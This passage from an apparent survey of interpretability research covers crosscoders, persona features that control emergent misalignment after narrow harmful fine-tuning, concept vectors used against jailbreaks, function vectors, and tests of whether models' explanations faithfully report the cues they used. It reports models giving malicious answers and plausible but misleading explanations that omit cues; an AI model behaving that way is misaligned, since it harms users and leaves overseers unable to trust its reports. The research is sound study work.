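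Minder and colleagues then tested whether the entries affected the chat model's predictions. They added selected entries to the original model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. For the first few tokens of a response, adding the half of the BatchTopK entries that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. With the older loss, the same ranking didn't identify the useful entries.

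Even the better crosscoder missed a lot. Adding all its entries closed 59% of the gap over full responses, but adding the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. Many of the entries specific to the chat model were most active on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at these markers alone worked at least as well as adding the half of the entries most specific to the chat model.

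A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different contexts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a partial remedy, which is to train a dictionary on the original model and then continue training the dictionary in stages that change the data and the model separately. If an entry changes when only the data change, that change can't be attributed to fine-tuning.

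### Persona features

Some of the best causal evidence for named features comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied this in GPT-4o using a dictionary of 2.1 million entries trained on activations for pretraining text. They ranked the entries by how much their activation rose after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that often elicit harmful answers. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 entries and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving most answers coherent.

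The most effective of the ten entries was active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and on prompts that tell the model to play such a character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Steering toward it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The first result is weaker evidence because Wang and colleagues chose the ten entries for having that effect. The suppression is stronger evidence, as is the fact that the change in the entry's activation separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

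Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were harmful, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. It might therefore serve as an early warning, but Wang and colleagues caution that theirs was an easy case because they already knew the bad behaviour, could trigger it easily, and compared models before and after a short, narrow fine-tuning. The overfitting result is also relevant to this kind of fine-tuning.

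Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice from the same field, so that changes caused by the field itself would cancel. Most of the entries that changed had nothing obvious to do with misalignment. From the names, they picked 25 to 39 promising ones per model and steered with each:

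| Model | Entries tried | Entries that worked | Highest misalignment from steering | Highest from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 25% |

For three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 entries chosen at random from those that had changed most. The highest coherent misalignment from each random entry averaged at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the entries they had picked. Because the random entries had also shifted a lot, this is good evidence that the names were informative. The size of an entry's shift didn't predict how well steering with it worked, so a list of the largest changes is a poor guide to which entries matter.

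Steering shows what an entry can do, not necessarily what it did during fine-tuning. In Gemma 3, steering with a single entry caused almost twice as much misalignment as fine-tuning, perhaps because it pushed that entry far beyond its normal range. Using an entry to suppress misalignment is closer to the right test, but the entries that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 didn't consistently suppress it. Suppression can also work indirectly. In one Gemma 2 model, strengthening an entry for polite expressions of uncertainty lowered misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25%, but that doesn't mean a lack of politeness had caused the misalignment.

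The persona entries existed before fine-tuning, so the results fit the idea that fine-tuning reconnects existing concepts. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role. But their dictionaries predate fine-tuning, so they could have missed new concepts. The researchers note that crosscoders might reveal these.

### Concept vectors from stories

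A name given to a dictionary entry after it is found can be doubted. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, instead start with 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts relevant to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories about each concept, matching each story with one about the opposite concept in the same setting. The concept vector is the difference of means between the two sets of stories. They computed these vectors for the original and instruction-tuned versions of three models.

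With eight stories per side, the vectors already separated new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. But two vectors for the same concept from separate samples had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. From those cosines, the formula given earlier for the agreement between two such vectors predicts 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories per side, and Scherbakov and colleagues found the same range.

Their first validation step tested detection in natural text. They searched samples of 128,000 chats and 128,000 passages of web text for tokens whose activations had a high or low cosine with each vector. They kept the 128 best candidates for each side and used a separate language model to judge whether the marked words expressed the concept. All 1,036 pairs had at least one confirmed example in every model, and between 920 and 953 had at least 64. The vectors therefore respond to more than the style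 of the synthetic stories. But one confirmed example among the best candidates from such a large sample is weak evidence, and a common contrast like formal and casual writing would produce many confirmed examples with almost any vector. Judging the same number of texts chosen with random vectors would show how much the concept vectors improve on chance.

The second step tested steering. For 1,035 of the pairs, Scherbakov and colleagues used 24 prompts that favoured neither side and added the vector, or its opposite, to the activations during the answer. A language model rated concept expression, relevance and fluency from 0 to 2, and they took the harmonic mean of the three ratings. At the best layer and strength, the average was between 1.18 and 1.27. This needs comparing with unsteered answers, since a fluent, relevant answer that expresses the concept only weakly would already score

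$$\frac{3}{1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2} = 1.5$$

while one that doesn't express it at all would score 0.

A later experiment did include a random control. It tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Steering Qwen3-8B away from the dangerous side of selected concepts lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079, while random vectors of the same size lowered it to 0.377. About a third of the drop could therefore come from disturbing the activations in any direction. On Llama, steering lowered the score less, from 0.340 to 0.201, but random vectors lowered it only to 0.332, so almost all of the drop was specific to the chosen concepts.

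These vectors could also help name what fine-tuning changed. One could compute the cosine between the average activation difference and each of the 1,036 vectors. If the vectors were random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine would be about 0.05, so a match would have to be well above that. A high cosine could still come from a related concept, a risk that Scherbakov and colleagues acknowledge for any single reading. To test whether the new behaviour depends on the named concept, one could undo the change along the matching vector alone and compare the effect with that of undoing it along closely related vectors.

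## Can a model that learns from examples in its prompt say what it used?

A large language model can learn a new class from labelled examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. The rule for the class exists only in the model's activations while it processes that prompt. Researchers can look for the rule there or ask the model which features it used. Asking is much easier, but the answer is generated text and may not describe how the model classified the input.

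### Finding the rule in the activations

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which the model should continue with "Yellow". To separate the rule from the question, they replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", and saved the activation of the last arrow at a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the arrow's activation with the saved one. Over 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither examples nor the saved activation, they reached only 10% to 20%. When the prompt contained examples of a different task, the models still performed the saved activation's task in 77% to 95% of cases.

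Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced such rules to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output at the end of prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms. Next, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the model could no longer infer the task, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. If this made the right answer more likely, the head probably carried information about the task. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects:

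$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the set $\mathcal{A}$ contained ten heads. Adding the vector while the model processed a word without examples raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the largest Llama 2 model, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only words that each model got right when given ten examples. Random changes to the activations would be unlikely to produce correct antonyms, so these results are strong evidence that the model can use the vector to perform the task.

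It's harder to say what the vector means. Todd and colleagues passed it through the model's output layer to see which words it made likely. The vector for plurals gave "cards" and "stocks", and the one for antonyms gave "counterpart" and "negate", but the one for capitalising words gave "Vanilla" and "Adapter". They then built new vectors that produced almost the same word probabilities, and tested whether these worked too:

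| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from its top 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

As with learned prompts, two vectors can give nearly the same reading but behave very differently. The model had also already learned the tasks in pretraining, so a function vector may only select an existing skill. A newly invented class might need more than one vector, and Hendel and colleagues say the same about complex tasks.

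### The same concept in another format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether a function vector represents only a concept, such as "antonym", or also the way the prompt presents it. They used four models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and seven concepts in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. For the same concept, the function vectors from open questions and from multiple choice were nearly perpendicular.

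They then selected heads in a different way, by how consistently a head's outputs were similar for prompts with the same concept, whatever the format. The sum of these heads' outputs is what they call a concept vector, a narrower use of the term than elsewhere in this field. None of the five highest-ranked heads was the same under both methods in any of the four models. In one test, they steered Llama 3.1 70B toward antonyms with a prompt that mixed antonyms and French translations and ended with the word "salty". These are the words, or beginnings of words, whose probability rose most:

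| Format of the examples | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), as in *sucré* and *doux* | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector has the stronger effect when the formats match, but "antonym" is an incomplete label for it. The concept vector fits the label better, but it generally had smaller effects on ambiguous prompts and almost none on prompts without examples. So the heads that best represent the concept aren't the ones that most affect the answer. This contrast arises partly because Opiełka and colleagues chose the concept vector's heads for being consistent across formats. Still, in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the two top-100 sets shared 28 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

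The model may not have formed a general rule. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that on several text datasets, language models performed much like logistic regression or a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples. When a model behaves like a nearest-neighbour classifier, "it resembles the third example" may be a better explanation than any concept. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, it would resemble a class average and could carry over whatever the examples share, including a background.

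### Can the model state the rule?

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, gave models 64 short texts labelled True or False according to a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The models had to classify new texts and, separately, state the rule. For the three rules that each model followed best, GPT-3 stated the rule correctly 7% of the time and GPT-4 did so 72% of the time. Both models are now several generations old, so the difference between their scores matters more than the scores themselves.

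Sherburn and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 until it followed ten rules with over 90% accuracy, even on texts altered to mislead it. It stated none of the rules correctly in 200 attempts. After further training on correct explanations, it still scored 0% on seven of the ten. The model could follow rules it could not state, although training it to output only True or False may also have made it worse at writing explanations.

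A correct statement of the rule is harder to interpret than a failure to state it. The examples were designed to identify the rule uniquely, so a different model could state it after reading the same prompt, without knowing how the first model classifies anything. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that a model's stated rules were highly consistent with its classifications, and concludes that both probably come from a common representation. But the model could also have inferred the rule from the examples separately, once to classify and once to state it.

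Ambiguous examples would distinguish between these explanations. Suppose every text labelled True starts with "lizard" and also contains a digit, while the others do neither. One could ask the model for the rule, then test it on texts with only one of the two features. If its stated rule is "starts with 'lizard'" but it labels texts by whether they contain a digit, its explanation is wrong, even though it fits every example. If the model's stated rules match its labels across many such prompts, and match them better than another model's stated rules do, they are evidence about the model itself.

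### What a judge can see

Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, asked four models that accept images to classify photos. Each prompt had two to four classes, with one or five example photos per class, from four datasets of everyday objects, textures, flowers and pets. Over 2,080 runs, the researchers requested either the label alone or the label with one of four kinds of explanation. The most formal kind used description logic, a language for writing class definitions that a program can check. For this, the model had to define each class by its visual features, list the features in the new photo, and derive the label from the two.

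| Requested output | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | LLaMA 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 96.9% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 88.5% |
| Short explanation | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 90.3% |
| List of features | 96.9% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 88.5% |
| If-then rules | 95.8% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% |
| Description logic | 96.2% | 92.4% | 83.0% | 88.9% |

Average accuracy fell from 93.8% with the label alone to 90.1% with description logic, and Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining is harder than predicting. But about five sixths of that drop came from Qwen. The other three models' accuracy changed by no more than about one standard error, and LLaMA's rose slightly. Qwen's logical explanations scored 1.06 on a scale from 1 to 5 for covering what is in the photo, so Qwen may have had more trouble with the format than with explaining.

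Another language model judged the explanations on nine criteria. It was given the new photo, the class names and the model's output, but not the example photos, so it could check whether a flower has yellow petals but not whether the examples had taught the model to look for them. In a test with a second judge, access to the examples barely changed the average score for how well an explanation distinguishes the classes. A judge given the whole prompt would still be rating plausibility, because it is never shown what the model does when the petals aren't yellow.

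This criterion also had the most consistent correlation with accuracy, at 0.30 to 0.35 for the three less formal kinds of explanation. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suggest that a model which finds the distinguishing features can both classify the photo and explain why. But the correlation may instead arise because the judge recognised wrong answers. If a model calls a pug a beagle, the judge can see the pug and will probably give a low score to any argument for "beagle".

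The class names are another problem, because a model that can already recognize a pug hardly needs the examples. Going from one to five examples per class raised accuracy by 7 points, so the examples had some effect. Replacing the names with arbitrary words would show how much the model learned from the prompt.

### Changing what the explanation mentions

A better way to test a stated reason is to change the feature it cites in the image. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) does this with 120 questions about photos and no labelled examples. After a model answers and explains, a language model picks out the visual feature the explanation cites and writes an instruction for an image editor. If the explanation cites a yellow traffic light, the editor can make it green. The model then answers the question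 again. The model scores 1 if its new answer fits the edit and its new explanation reflects the change, and 0 otherwise.

Average scores ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 11B to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They depended a lot on the language model that chose the features and judged the results. Replacing it lowered Gemini's score to 0.555, a drop about half as large as the gap between the best and worst models. The test also can't detect when a model leaves out a feature it used. A model that relies on stripes and grass but cites only stripes may pass, because changing the stripes changes its answer.

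*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) can detect omissions because it chooses the change without looking at the explanation. For 5,307 examples from two datasets, A-OKVQA and SNLI-VE, an image editor removed one object from the photo. (Some examples share a photo, so there were 3,361 different photos.) For eight models, the study measured how much the answer probabilities moved and whether either explanation, before or after the edit, mentioned the object. If explanations are faithful, they should mention the objects whose removal matters most. The main score is the correlation between the two:

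| Order of output | A-OKVQA | SNLI-VE |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, then explanation | 0.303 | 0.264 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 0.200 | 0.129 |

Even the highest of these correlations, 0.303, is low, since it means that mentions account for about 9% of the variance in the probability shifts. One might also expect reasoning written before the answer to do better, because it can influence the answer.

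Noise may explain part of the difference. A control run on one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used photos from 500 SNLI-VE examples that had passed through the editor with nothing removed. When the model answered first, the average shift was 0.035, compared with 0.096 when the editor removed an object. When it reasoned first, the shifts were 0.079 and 0.138, so more than half of the average shift occurred with nothing removed, perhaps because small changes in the image led to different reasoning. Such variation lowers the correlation even if the explanations are equally good.

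The study also reports a simpler score, which counts a failure only if the top answer changes and neither explanation mentions the object. Its averages were high, between 0.895 and 0.951. But in the control sample, removing an object changed Qwen's top answer only 9.4% of the time when it answered first, so a model that never mentioned the object would still have scored 0.906.

### Patterns in the examples

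Neither image test used labelled examples, so neither shows whether a model can report what it picked up from them. Turpin and colleagues tested this with text in 2023. They reordered the options in the example questions so that the correct answer was always first, then checked whether models leaned toward the first option in new questions without mentioning the pattern in their explanations. The models often gave plausible but misleading reasons.

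In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) repeated the test on newer language models. Models trained to reason mentioned easier cues, such as marks on the correct answers, more often than other models did. But even the models trained to reason rarely mentioned the order of the options when it affected their answers.

Some of those omissions may occur because the cue didn't affect the answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues asked each question twice, once with the cue pointing to the right answer and once with it pointing to a wrong one, and examined the cases in which the model followed the cue both times. Suppose 20 answers change in the cue's direction and 8 in the opposite direction. About 8 of the 20 then probably changed by chance, so a perfectly faithful model would mention the cue in only about 12 of the 20, or 60%. But chance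 can't explain the near-zero rates the researchers found in a related test of image models that weren't trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

In that test, the models mentioned a cue no more often after 25 examples with it than after none. For the models without reinforcement learning, the examples didn't significantly increase the cue's effect either. So a preference for the first option may come from earlier training, and a model that doesn't mention the pattern in its prompt may not have learned it from the examples.

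When Balasubramanian and colleagues showed models photos of water birds and land birds, some against the wrong background, all the models cited the background as a reason at significant rates. With photos of celebrities, gender affected the models' answers about hair colour, but no model cited it as a reason. The researchers suspect that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. If so, an explanation that cites a background such as grass may be informative, but leaving out a cue that seems less reasonable to use, such as gender, doesn't show that the model ignored it.

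For a few-shot classifier, one can edit the example photos and leave the new photo unchanged. For instance, the model could classify a photo of a zebra on sand twice, first with example zebras on grass and then with the same examples edited to replace the grass with sand. If "zebra" becomes more likely the second time, and an edit that changes nothing doesn't have the same effect, the background of the examples mattered. A faithful explanation of the first answer should then mention that background.
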